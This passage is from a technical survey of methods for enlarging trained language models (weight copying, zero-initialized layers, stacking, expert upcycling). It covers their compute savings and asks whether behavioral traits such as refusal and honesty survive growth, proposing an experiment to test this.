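Suppose *x* = 1, the correct output is 7, and the loss is ½(*y* − 7)². Then *e* = 6 − 7 = −1. Both copies have a gradient of −2 for the outgoing weight and −1.5 for the incoming one. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves both copies to *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 2.15. They are still identical and will stay identical at every later step. The layer has twice as many weights but can't learn anything the original layer couldn't.

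In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a symmetry lock and show that it also affects whole weight matrices. It persists under the common optimizer AdamW and under Muon, a newer optimizer designed to make the updates to different weights less alike.

### Breaking the tie

One remedy is to split the outgoing weight unevenly:

*y* = 1 · ReLU(2*x*) + 2 · ReLU(2*x*)

The output is still 6 for *x* = 1. But the gradients for the incoming weights are now −1 and −2, so the same training step moves them to 2.1 and 2.2. With a single input, the two neurons still respond to the same thing, but a real neuron has thousands of incoming weights, so its copies can come to respond to different patterns. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, giving the copies outgoing weights of *αv* and *βv*, where *v* is the original weight, *α* + *β* = 1 and *α* ≠ *β*.

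Another remedy is to add noise to the weights. If one incoming weight changes from 2 to 2.1, the network computes 1.5 · ReLU(2.1*x*) + 1.5 · ReLU(2*x*), and the two copied neurons receive different updates. But the output for *x* = 1 is now 6.15 instead of 6, so the larger network no longer matches the small one exactly.

Yu and colleagues leave the copied weights identical to the originals but make the optimizer update them differently. AdamW uses running averages of each weight's past gradients in computing its next update. They keep these averages for the original weights and reset them to zero for the copies. They also raise the learning rate for the copies alone, to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps. Resetting the averages for all the weights, or giving the copies the same averages as the originals, left the symmetry lock in place and led to a higher final loss.

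New neurons don't have to be copies at all. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, give new neurons outgoing weights of zero:

*y* = 3 · ReLU(2*x*) + 0 · ReLU(*wx*)

The new neuron's outgoing weight starts at zero, so the neuron has no effect at first, whatever its incoming weight *w* is. *w* can therefore be random, which avoids a tie. At the first step, the gradient for the outgoing weight is *e* · ReLU(*wx*), which is generally not zero, while the gradient for *w* is *e* · 0 · *x* = 0. The outgoing weight therefore changes first, and *w* starts changing one step later.

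The same idea works for attention heads, but one of Gesmundo and Maile's six expansions, which lengthens the query and key vectors, needs a correction. A head compares two tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector and dividing by √*k*, where *k* is the length of each vector. Adding zeros to the key vector doesn't change the product, but the longer vectors increase the divisor. If the vectors grow from 64 to 256 numbers, the divisor doubles, so the developer has to double the existing key weights to compensate.

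### Normalization gets in the way

Most models rescale the numbers in the residual stream at every layer to keep training stable. Layer normalization, the older method, computes

LN(*x*) = *ω*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in the stream for one token, and *ω* and *β* are learned. This makes every number depend on all the others. Suppose the stream holds (1, 2, 6). The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 2.16, so before *ω* and *β* apply, the 1 becomes (1 − 3)/2.16 = −0.93. If a developer widens the stream to five numbers by copying the second and the first, it holds (1, 2, 6, 2, 1). Now the mean is 2.4, the standard deviation is 1.85, and the 1 becomes −0.75. The model no longer gives the same outputs.

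Copying every number equally often solves this, because the mean and standard deviation then stay the same. But the developer can only multiply the width by a whole number this way, so going from 512 to 768 would be impossible.

Wang, Su and colleagues fill the new places with the average instead, which gives (1, 2, 6, 3, 3). The mean is still 3, so the new numbers normalize to zero. The standard deviation falls from 2.16 to 1.67, so the old numbers come out too large by a factor of √(5/3). Multiplying *ω* by √(3/5) corrects this and gives the original output followed by zeros.

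Yao and colleagues change the normalization itself. They give each number a mask value *c*, which is 1 for old numbers and 0 for new ones, and compute the mean as

*μ* = Σ*cᵢxᵢ* / Σ*cᵢ*,

with a matching formula for the standard deviation. The new numbers then have no influence, whatever their weights are. During training, the developer gradually raises the mask from 0 to 1, after which the model is an ordinary larger one. While the mask is exactly zero, the new weights receive no gradient, so they begin to learn only as it rises.

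Many newer models use RMSNorm, which makes exact growth easier because it divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Gesmundo and Maile add zeros to the stream and multiply the normalization weights by √(old width/new width).

### Adding layers that do nothing at first

Because each part of a layer adds its result to the residual stream, a new block *B* changes nothing if its contribution is zero. One way to arrange this is to multiply the block by a number *α* that starts at zero:

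*y* = *x* + *αB*(*x*), with *α* = 0

If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, the gradient for *α* is *g* · *B*(*x*), which is generally not zero. The gradients for the weights inside *B* all contain the factor *α*, so they are zero while *α* is zero. This means only *α* can change at the first step, and the rest of the block can change once *α* is no longer zero.

The other common way is to start with *W* = 0 in a block *B*(*x*) = *W* · *h*(*x*), where *W* holds the block's output weights. *W* then changes at the first training step, and the weights inside *h* start to change at the second. A full layer needs this twice, once for its attention heads and once for its feed-forward network. If the developer sets every weight in the block to zero, *h*(*x*) is also zero, and no weight in the block receives a gradient. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*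 (Bu, 2025) confirmed that the new layer then never learns.

LEMON also has a version in which every weight can be trained immediately. It copies each neuron in the new block and gives the two copies opposite outgoing weights, such as 1.5 and −1.5, so their contributions cancel without any weight having to be zero.

These methods suit models that normalize inside each block, as GPT-style models do. The original BERT normalizes after adding the block's result, so even a block that adds nothing can change the stream. Yao and colleagues' mask handles both designs, because it blends the new layer with a path around it:

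*y* = *c* · Layer(*x*) + (1 − *c*) · *x*

At *c* = 0 the model skips the layer completely, and at *c* = 1 the path around it is gone.

### Stacking and other inexact methods

Stacking repeats the trained layers as a group, so a model with layers 1, 2, 3 becomes one with layers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. This changes the outputs, because the repeated layers change the stream a second time. If a layer increased a number by 10 percent, applying it twice would increase that number by 21 percent. The copies sit at different depths and receive different inputs, so ties aren't a problem.

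In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared stacking with seven alternatives. They trained a model with 400 million weights on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion weights, and trained it on 97.5 billion more tokens. The table shows how much faster or slower each method was than training the large model from scratch, counting the small model's training.

| How the new weights start | Deeper model | Wider model |
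|---|---|---|
| Copies of the old ones | 49.1% faster | 0.7% slower |
| Learned from the old ones | 48.6% faster | 15.4% slower |
| Zero | 46.6% faster | 17.9% slower |
| Random | 25.7% slower | 13.8% slower |

Stacking, the copying method for depth, was the fastest, but starting the new weights at zero, so that they contribute nothing at first, was nearly as fast. In this experiment, keeping the small model's exact behavior at the start would have been only slightly slower than stacking.

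An exact copy of the small model isn't necessarily the best start for fast learning. Du and colleagues also tried mixing 20 percent random noise into the copied weights of the wider model, which had started as an exact copy. After 40 billion tokens, it scored 0.41 points higher on average than without the noise. The noise may have helped by making duplicated weights differ, which would fit Yu and colleagues' results.

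Depth up-scaling adds layers to a finished model and then continues its pretraining. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *MIDUS*, describe the usual form, in which the developer chooses certain layers and inserts a copy after each. If the model has layers *B*₀ to *B*₃ and the developer picks *B*₁ and *B*₃, the result is

*B*₀, *B*₁, *B̃*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃, *B̃*₃,

where the tilde marks an inserted copy. A model called SOLAR instead repeated whole groups of neighboring layers. Plain copies change the outputs, but a developer can avoid this by setting some of their weights to zero, as LLaMA Pro did. Kim and colleagues replace the feed-forward network of each inserted layer with a table of stored values that the model looks up. All the values start at zero, so the enlarged model begins as an exact copy.

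LiGO, which Wang, Panda and colleagues published in 2023, learns a linear map *M* that turns the small model's weights, *θ*, into the large model's starting weights, *Mθ*. A new layer might, for example, start as 70 percent of one old layer plus 30 percent of another. A short training phase adjusts *M* to lower the large model's loss, and ordinary training follows. An unrestricted map from one billion weights to two billion would need 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice *M* must have a simple structure. The large model's starting outputs need not match the small model's.

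### From one feed-forward network to many

A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more weights without using them all for every token. The layer's output is

*F*(*x*) = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *fᵢ*(*x*),

where the sum covers the chosen experts, *fᵢ* is an expert and *gᵢ* the importance the router gives it. An ordinary model, which uses all its weights for every token, is called dense.

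To upcycle a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, a developer copies its feed-forward network several times and adds a router with random weights. The copies, called experts, are identical at first, so if the importances of the chosen experts add up to 1, the output is the same as before. With importances of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, *F*(*x*) = 0.6*f*(*x*) + 0.4*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). Some routers divide the importance among all the experts and then use only the top few. If two of eight equally important experts are chosen, their importances add up to only 0.25, and the layer's output shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

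The experts can become different because the router sends them different tokens. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often speed this up by adding 50 percent noise or more, so the copies are no longer exact. When Wang, Ding and colleagues doubled the number of experts in a model that already had a trained router, 1 percent noise was enough. It raised average benchmark accuracy by about a point compared with exact duplicates, while randomly initialized new experts did much worse.

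### The methods compared

| Method | What it enlarges | Are the outputs preserved? | What breaks the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Net | Width, depth | Yes, but uneven copying fails with layer normalization | Noise, which makes the copy inexact |
| LEMON | Width, depth | Yes | Unequal outgoing weights |
| Masked growth (Yao and colleagues) | Width, heads, depth | Yes | Random new weights behind a mask |
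| Zero output weights (Gesmundo and Maile) | Width, heads, depth | Yes | Random incoming weights |
| SPARKLING | Width | Yes, when it doubles the width by copying | Different optimizer treatment for the copies |
| Stacking | Depth | No | The copies' different positions |
| Depth up-scaling | Depth | Only if the new layers add nothing at first | The copies' different positions |
| LiGO | Width, depth | No | The learned map |
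| Upcycling | Number of feed-forward networks | Yes, if the importances add up to 1 and there is no noise | The router, often with noise |

### How much compute does growth save?

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights in use and *D* the number of tokens. If a developer trains a small model for *D*₁ tokens and the enlarged one for *D*₂, the total is 6(*N*(small) × *D*₁ + *N*(large) × *D*₂). Published savings are hard to compare because some leave out the first term, the small model's training. Wang, Su and colleagues report that LEMON saved 33.2 percent for BERT and 56.7 percent for an image classifier, but these figures include only the large model's training. Leaving out the small model's training is reasonable if that model already exists for another reason.

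Du and colleagues count the compute used to train both the small model and the larger one. In their largest test, they stacked a small model to 7 billion weights. It reached the same loss as a model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, using the compute of only 194 billion. They call this a 54.6 percent speedup (300/194 = 1.546), which means about 35 percent less compute. Making the model two to four times larger worked best. Stacking a small model with random weights gave no benefit, so the gain came from what the small model had learned, not from the repeated structure.

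Bu reports much larger savings from starting with almost no layers. The small model had one layer or none, only the parts that turn tokens into numbers and numbers into predictions. Bu trained it for 80 percent of the steps, expanded it to a 60-layer model with 7 billion weights, and trained that for the remaining 20 percent. With a one-layer model of 0.27 billion weights, the cost relative to ordinary training is

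0.8 × 0.27/7 + 0.2 = 0.23,

a saving of about 77 percent. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the loss from ordinary training. A large model trained from scratch for only the last 20 percent of the steps did clearly worse, so the tiny model had contributed something.

Du and colleagues found that growing a model from a single layer was worse than training from scratch. The learning-rate schedule may partly explain why Bu's results differed. Bu kept the learning rate constant until shortly before the end, which gave the new layers time to learn. With the more common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate throughout training, Bu's language models failed to catch up if they were grown after about the halfway point.

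However, Bu's method would be useless for passing on a character trait. A model without layers has no attention, so it predicts the next token without using the tokens before the current one. It can't recognize a harmful request or a user's mistake, so any character the final model has must form after the growth.

SPARKLING starts from a model that has learned much more. Yu and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 2.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, widened it, and trained it on another 100 billion. When they doubled the width of both the experts and the residual stream, the whole run took 35 percent less compute than training the wide model on all 200 billion tokens.

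| Method | Final loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Wide model from scratch | 2.2225 | 60.89 |
| Plain copying | 2.2615 | 60.89 |
| SPARKLING | 2.2415 | 62.55 |

SPARKLING closed about half of the loss gap between plain copying and training from scratch. Its benchmark average was higher than that of training from scratch, but this may overstate the improvement, because more than half of the gain came from one of the 12 tests, arithmetic, which rose by 11 points.

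Even after exact growth, the larger model soon stops matching the small one. Wang, Su and colleagues enlarged an image classifier without losing accuracy, but its accuracy dropped as soon as training resumed, and it dropped more with a higher learning rate. A lower rate reduced the drop but led to a less accurate final model. A developer may therefore have to choose between keeping the large model close to the small one and making it as accurate as possible. Loss curves can't show how much of the small model's behavior survives this further training.

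### Growing a model after long training

Most of these experiments enlarged a model early in its training. Wang, Ding and colleagues studied models that had trained for much longer, and compared stacking with repeating each layer in place, so that layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Repeating in place began to work better than stacking once the small model had trained on about 20 tokens per active weight, a common rule of thumb for the most efficient amount of training.

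They explain this by the size of the weights, which in well-trained models rises gradually, on average, from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer right after the last, so the size drops there by about ten times the usual difference between neighboring layers. Repeating each layer in place keeps the gradual rise. Bu saw almost no difference between the two arrangements, possibly because those models hadn't trained long enough to develop the pattern.

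In the largest experiment, Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 17 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They doubled its depth, trained it on 300 billion more tokens, doubled the number of experts to reach 70 billion weights, and trained it on a final 100 billion. Its average accuracy was 64.2 percent, 6.2 points above a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. The paper's headline figure is this difference expressed as a relative gain of 10.6 percent. The comparison does not count the compute used to train the 17B model.

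Wang, Ding and colleagues grew a model from 3 to 6 billion weights in a smaller experiment that gives a fairer idea of the benefit. When they fixed the amount of compute used after growth, later checkpoints generally gave better results. Final accuracy was 42.1 percent when they started from the checkpoint at step 8,000 and 49.0 percent when they started from the one at step 88,000. When they fixed the total compute instead, growth was about as good as training from scratch, and the latest checkpoints did worst because they left too little compute for training the larger model. The researchers recommend using at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

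### The longer the small model trained, the less the large one gains

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how a model's earlier training affects what it gains later. They did more than 450 runs, with base models from 15 million to 1 billion weights. In some runs they enlarged the model, by stacking or by widening it. In others they kept its size and continued training on code or mathematics. They varied the number of tokens before the change, *D*₁, and after it, *D*₂, and found that the final loss followed

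*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁) + *E*.

Here *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other constants are positive. The first power means that a better-trained small model gives the large one a better start. The second describes how quickly further training lowers the loss. The size of its exponent is *α*₂ − *α*₃ log *D*₁, which shrinks as *D*₁ grows, so the longer the small model trained, the less the enlarged model gains from each additional token.

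For example, if *α*₂ were 0.39 and *α*₃ were 0.01 (invented values, with natural logarithms), the strength would be 0.16 after 10 billion tokens of small-model training, and each doubling of *D*₂ would remove 10.5 percent of the loss above *E*. After a trillion tokens, the strength would be 0.114, and each doubling would remove 7.6 percent.

The term with *α*₃ matters most for growth. Liew and Kato tested the formula by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the others. For stacking, removing the term raised the typical error from 0.0028 to 0.0078. For continued training on code, the error rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0021. They also found that long-trained models had larger gradients after the change. This suggests that the models' weights had settled where further training is harder, but it doesn't prove the cause.

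This result is compatible with Wang, Ding and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints give better results for a fixed additional budget. A long-trained model starts ahead and improves more slowly, so it can still be ahead when a limited budget runs out. Rearranging the formula shows when the lead would disappear:

*L* − *E* = *A* × *D*₂^(−*α*₂) × *D*₁^(−(*α*₁ − *α*₃ log *D*₂))

When log *D*₂ equals *α*₁/*α*₃, the exponent of *D*₁ is zero, so how long the small model was trained makes no difference. Beyond that point, training the small model longer would make the large one worse.

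Nobody has confirmed this last prediction. Liew and Kato enlarged a 15-million-weight model and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. They also saw no crossover when they grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights. The formula must fail when *D*₁ is extremely long, because it implies that further training would then raise the loss.

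They did find that in the test with 1 billion weights, the enlarged models had a lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook them as the number of tokens increased. The enlarged models fell behind even though this comparison counted only *D*₂, which leaves out the small model's training. Du and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained a stacked model with 410 million weights on 750 billion tokens and predicted that its advantage would last beyond 8 trillion. But the small model they stacked had trained on only 10 billion tokens, and the speedup had already fallen from 53 percent at 400 billion tokens to 31 percent at 700 billion.

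These results create a tradeoff for a developer who wants to grow the best-behaved of several small models. Du and colleagues fitted a formula for the best time to stack. For a 7B model with a budget of about 300 billion tokens, that time is after the small model has trained on only about 20 billion. After so little training, a model may not yet show reliably how honest or sycophantic it will be. Training the small models for longer would help the developer choose between them, but the large model would then gain less from the rest of its training.

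## Does a grown model keep the behavior of the small one?

Function-preserving growth leaves every trait score unchanged at the moment of growth, because the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the small one. Stacking does not guarantee that the outputs will match.

But two models with the same outputs can still respond differently to training. The one-neuron network *y* = 3 · ReLU(2*x*) and its two-neuron Net2Net copy both output 6 for *x* = 1. After one training step toward the correct output of 7, with a learning rate of 0.1, the original outputs 7.36 and the copy outputs 7.31. A real model trains for many thousands of steps after growth.

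This is a particular problem for refusal, which mostly takes shape in post-training. A developer would post-train and test each small model, then take the base model behind the best one, enlarge it, continue its pretraining and post-train the result. Exact growth preserves the base model's outputs, but the developer wants to preserve the assistant's behavior. Enlarging the finished assistant instead would preserve its refusals exactly at first. But the new weights add nothing until the developer trains them, and that training may change the refusals.

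### A family grown from one small model

Yano, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that something of the small model survives, in *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion*. They trained a model with 1 billion weights, then enlarged it to 2, 4 and 8 billion in turn, training it further on educational web text after each step. In the longer of their two setups, the four stages used 40, 60, 120 and 240 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a separate model of each size from random weights. The grown family took about 25 percent less compute and did about as well on benchmarks. Their method copies both neurons and layers, so growth itself changes the outputs somewhat.

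To see how alike neighboring sizes were, they computed the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions on 10,000 held-out texts:

| Pair of models | Trained separately | Grown | Grown, with adjusted learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B and 2B | 0.282 | 0.216 | 0.254 |
| 2B and 4B | 0.309 | 0.227 | 0.254 |
| 4B and 8B | 0.458 | 0.338 | 0.352 |

The grown pairs were 23 to 27 percent closer than the separately trained ones. In the family in the last column, the smallest model had a learning rate five times as high, and each larger model had a lower one. These rates gave the best benchmark scores, but the grown pairs were only 10 to 23 percent closer than separately trained ones.

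Another of their comparisons is more informative because it keeps the large model fixed. The divergence was 0.338 between the grown 8B model and its 4B parent, and 0.428 between the same 8B model and the separately trained 4B model. Because the two 4B models predicted text about equally well, the 8B model probably inherited some peculiarities of its parent and kept them through a long period of further training. The 8B model also accepted 93.2 percent of the next tokens its parent proposed, compared with 87.2 percent of those the other 4B model proposed. Yano and colleagues grew only one family with each learning-rate scheme, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary with a new seed.

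Closer word predictions don't prove that a trait survived, because the KL divergence is an average over all tokens and a trait may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a model refuses, and at that token one model refuses 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The divergence there is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76. If the two models agree everywhere else, their average divergence is 0.0018, about half a percent of the figure for the grown 4B and 8B models. One model could therefore refuse almost everything the other answers with hardly any effect on the average. Educational web text also contains few harmful requests.

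The divergence can also rise when a trait stays the same. For example, a larger model that knows more facts will predict names and dates differently even if it is just as honest as before.

Yano and colleagues suggest that safety filters tuned for one model in a grown family would probably work for the others with little adjustment, but they did not test this. After post-training, they measured only the quality of the models' conversational answers.

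### Freezing the old weights

A developer could try to protect the small model's behavior by freezing its weights and training only the new ones. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grow, Don't Overwrite* with a Gemma 3 model of 1 billion weights. They doubled the width of its feed-forward networks by copying neurons, as Net2Net does, so the enlarged model initially behaved exactly like the original. They then fine-tuned it on a new task, such as English-to-French translation or entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

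Forgetting was measured with WinoGrande, a test of common sense. After ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment, the original model's accuracy on WinoGrande fell to nearly zero. The enlarged model, with its old weights frozen, learned the new tasks about as well as the original did and kept almost all of its WinoGrande accuracy. The results were similar for a model with 4 billion weights.

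Avoiding a near-zero score on WinoGrande is weak evidence that a model kept its character. The questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A score near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in the expected format, and a model could easily keep answering in that format while becoming more sycophantic.

Adila and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. For each task, they found the ten attention heads that mattered most, averaged each head's activations and added the averages into a single vector. After fine-tuning on entailment, the enlarged model's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original model's, compared with 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. These vectors represent tasks, and it is unknown whether persona vectors would be as stable.

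The mathematics experiments used a partly frozen version, which trains the incoming weights of both the old and the new neurons and freezes all the outgoing ones. It learned mathematics better than the fully frozen version, but forgot slightly more as more layers were enlarged. Each old neuron and its copy should stay identical, because nothing in training makes them differ. The partly frozen version may therefore amount to fine-tuning part of the original network, in which case the freezing protects the old abilities and the added neurons contribute little.

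Freezing the old weights does not always prevent forgetting, either. Adila and colleagues added whole layers that contributed nothing at first and trained only those layers. The model still forgot severely, and it forgot more as they added more layers. Even when the old weights stay fixed, new layers can alter everything that passes through them.

### Added capacity does not protect old behavior

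In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) measured this kind of forgetting more directly. Lok trained a model with 253 million weights and 12 layers on Wikipedia articles, then added 36 layers to reach 857 million weights. Immediately after this growth, the larger model's outputs were identical to the original's to the last digit. Lok then froze the old weights and trained the new layers on books, and in some runs on computer code after that.

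The table gives perplexity on earlier text, with the range over three seeds. A perplexity of 26 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 26 equally likely tokens.

| Training after growth | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, old weights frozen | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 |
| Code after books, old weights frozen | Books | 28 | 437–481 |
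| New text with some old text mixed in, all weights trained | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 126–128 |

The first row is the most relevant to growth because it covers what the small model had learned. After training on books, the enlarged model typically gave the correct next token in a Wikipedia article only 28 percent as much probability as before. The larger rise in the second row is for books, which the model learned only after it had grown.

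In the frozen runs, the larger model still contained the small model unchanged. Removing the new layers would have restored the small model's behavior exactly, but with them in place the larger model behaved differently.

Lok also checked whether the added layers had lost their usefulness. Each new layer has a gate, a number that multiplies its contribution and starts at zero. Lok measured how the outputs change when each gate's value increases slightly, then counted how many of these 36 effects were independent. All 36 were independent right after the model was enlarged and after every run, even when the model had lost most of what it had learned.

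The one-weight model *y* = *θx* shows how this is possible. The derivative of *y* with respect to *θ* is *x* whether *θ* is 1 or 5, so the model can vary in exactly one way in both cases. But its outputs are five times as large when *θ* is 5, so the number of ways a model can change does not determine how it currently behaves.

These tests are harsh because a developer who enlarges a model would usually continue with the same mixture of text, so the model would keep training on what it had already learned. Lok's third condition included some old text and still went badly, but Lok tried only one proportion. All the grown models also came from a single base model. None of the experiments trained that base model on the new text without enlarging it, so the results don't show that growth causes forgetting, only that an exact start doesn't prevent it.

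Continuing to train on the same mixture would preserve some kinds of behavior better than others. Knowledge should last, because it keeps helping the model predict the text. A trait that one run acquired by chance doesn't help in this way, since other runs learned the same text equally well without it, so it can last only if further training happens not to change it. Yano and colleagues' 8B model suggests that some peculiarities do last, but nobody has checked whether refusal or honesty is among them.

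### Stacked models reason better at the same loss

Growing a model can also make it better at some things than both the small model and an ordinary large one. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) trained models in stages, each time copying a block of layers from the middle of the network and inserting the copy next to the original. They compared these models with ordinary ones trained on the same data. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a different family of models. Losses are comparable only within a study, and the last two columns are scores out of 100.

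| Study and size | Model | Loss | Recalling facts | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues, 2B | Ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 27.1 |
| | Grown | 1.929 | 15.7 | 38.2 |
| Saunshi and colleagues, 8B | Ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| | Grown | 1.844 | 21.8 | 43.1 |
| Kapl and colleagues, 1.7B | Ordinary | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| | Grown | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 |

The grown models predicted text no better and recalled facts about equally well, but they solved clearly more word problems. Kapl and colleagues raised the word-problem score to 18.6 with a slightly different choice of middle layers. Most of these figures come from single runs, so chance could explain any one of them, but it is unlikely to explain them all because the advantage appeared at several sizes and in two independent studies.

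The choice of layers to copy matters. When Saunshi and colleagues copied the last layers of the 2B model instead of the middle ones, it scored 24.5 on word problems, below the ordinary model.

Growth also had a lasting effect on the models' internals. Saunshi and colleagues found that the copied blocks still had similar weights at the end of training. In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary model, accuracy on one reasoning test reached its final level by layer 18 of 24, while in the grown models it kept rising until the last layer. The repeated layers may explain the grown models' advantage. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports the same advantage in looped models, which send their activations through the same layers several times, but the cause is still unknown.

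Later training can shrink or enlarge such an effect. After further training on mathematical web pages, the lead of Kapl and colleagues' grown 1.7B model on word problems fell from 2.3 to 0.7 points. In their 360M models, the lead rose from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

Reasoning is an ability, not a character trait, but the result shows that growth can change a model's behavior without changing its loss. If growth also makes every model somewhat more compliant, for example, a developer might mistake this for a trait the large model inherited from the small one. Comparing several grown models avoids this mistake, because an effect they all share can't explain why one refuses more than another.

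### Truthfulness scores before and after growth

A limited search found no study that measured refusal, sycophancy, social bias or persona before and after growing a model, and none that enlarged a finished assistant and checked whether its safety training survived. The closest measure is TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions that some papers on growth include among their benchmarks.

In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 16 billion weights, then used function-preserving growth to enlarge it to 51 billion and then 101 billion. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 38.9 to 40.1 and then 41.5. Each increase is smaller than the test's standard error of about 1.7 points, although using the same questions each time removes some of that noise. They did not train a model of the same size from scratch for comparison, because that would have cost too much. They treated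 TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge and expected the score to rise with more training.

In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) enlarged Mistral 7B from 32 to 48 layers by joining two copies of it, one without its last eight layers and the other without its first eight. Performance dropped at first but recovered quickly with further pretraining. Mistral 7B scored 42.2 on TruthfulQA, and the enlarged base model scored 45.0. Post-training changed the score far more than growth did, raising it to 71.4. Mistral's own assistant, built from the small model with different post-training, scored 68.3.

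The number and position of added layers can matter too. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) reports a score of 37.8 with one added block and 41.7 with 32. Stacking eight blocks at the front of the model instead gave a score of 22.5, and scores on most other benchmarks also collapsed.

These scores rose modestly in the successful cases, as they might in any model that gets larger and trains for longer. They can't show whether a chance difference between runs survives growth. Two of the studies enlarged only one small model each. *LLaMA Pro* also includes an enlarged Mistral 7B, which scored 48.3, but Llama and Mistral models come from different recipes. To test for inheritance, researchers would need to enlarge at least two small models that come from one recipe but score differently, and check whether the difference reappears after growth.

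Further training risks changing a finished assistant's behavior even if the model stays the same size. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests and then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models that had learned fixed refusal phrases soon refused much less often, while those that had learned to explain why a request is harmful kept more of their refusals. So if an enlarged assistant refuses less after further training, a developer needs to know whether the same training would have changed the small assistant just as much.

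### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle the question at a small scale by combining growth with the nested design that Chang and colleagues used for refusal:

1. Pretrain five small models from one recipe with different seeds. Post-train each one twice and record its refusal rate on every prompt, along with its scores for honesty, sycophancy and bias.
2. Enlarge each of the five base models to twice its size, and continue its pretraining on the same mixture of text. Do this twice per model with different seeds, which gives ten large models.
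3. Train five models of the large size from new random weights, on as many tokens in total as the grown ones have seen.
4. Continue training each small model without enlarging it, on the same text that its enlarged versions receive.
5. Post-train all of these models twice in the same way, and give them the same prompts.

The main comparison is between large models. If growth passes on a refusal profile, two large models grown from the same small one should agree better than two grown from different small ones. Let *r*(same) and *r*(different) be these two correlations after Spearman's correction, and *r*(post) the correlation between two post-trainings of one large model. Then

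share inherited = (*r*(same) − *r*(different)) / (*r*(post) − *r*(different))

is the part of the variation between the large base models that goes back to the small ones. With invented values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.98, the share is 0.09/0.17, or 53 percent. If *r*(same) were only 0.81, nothing would have survived.

A high share would not quite prove that the trait itself survived, because the small model might influence the large one's refusals without the two resembling each other. For example, a small model that often refuses medical questions could lead to large ones that often refuse legal questions. The researchers should therefore also compare each large model with all five small ones. Five small models can be paired one-to-one with five large ones in 120 ways. If the correct pairing gave the best overall match, the *p*-value would be 1/120, or about 0.008.

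Average refusal rates would be much less informative than the refusal profile, because the profile contains thousands of prompts. In Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining run accounted for a standard deviation of about 2.7 points in the average rate, and the post-training seed for about 2.1. With five small models, the estimated fraction of a difference in average rate that survives would have a standard error of about 0.2 at best. The 95 percent interval would be roughly ±0.6, too wide to tell whether half of the difference survives or all of it.

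Comparing the grown models with those trained from scratch shows whether growth shifts a trait in general, as stacking does for reasoning. If a small model also loses its refusal profile when it is trained further without being enlarged, the loss comes from the further training rather than the growth.

An exactly grown model starts out behaving identically to its parent, so testing the large models at several points after growth would also show how quickly they diverge. Repeating the experiment with a lower learning rate would show whether a developer can slow this divergence, and how much ability the model loses as a result.

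The experiment is affordable with small models of a billion weights. Each takes about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain, and researchers could reuse some of the public DataDecide models. The whole design takes about 37,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $75,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, assuming that doubling the size doubles the compute per token and that the grown models train for as long after growth as the small ones did before it.

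## What could be gained by choosing the best-behaved run?

Nobody has run the growth experiment, but a developer can already estimate how much choosing the best-behaved run would help if a trait survived. The gain depends on the number of runs, how much they really differ, and how noisy the test is.

### The expected gain

Suppose each run's observed score is its true run effect (how far the run lies from the average of its recipe) plus noise, and both are normally distributed. The best-looking of *n* runs then lies on average *c*(*n*) standard deviations from the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates these values. *c*(*n*) is 0.85 for three runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.97 for 25. Part of that lead is luck, and the real part is the share of the variance that comes from true run effects:

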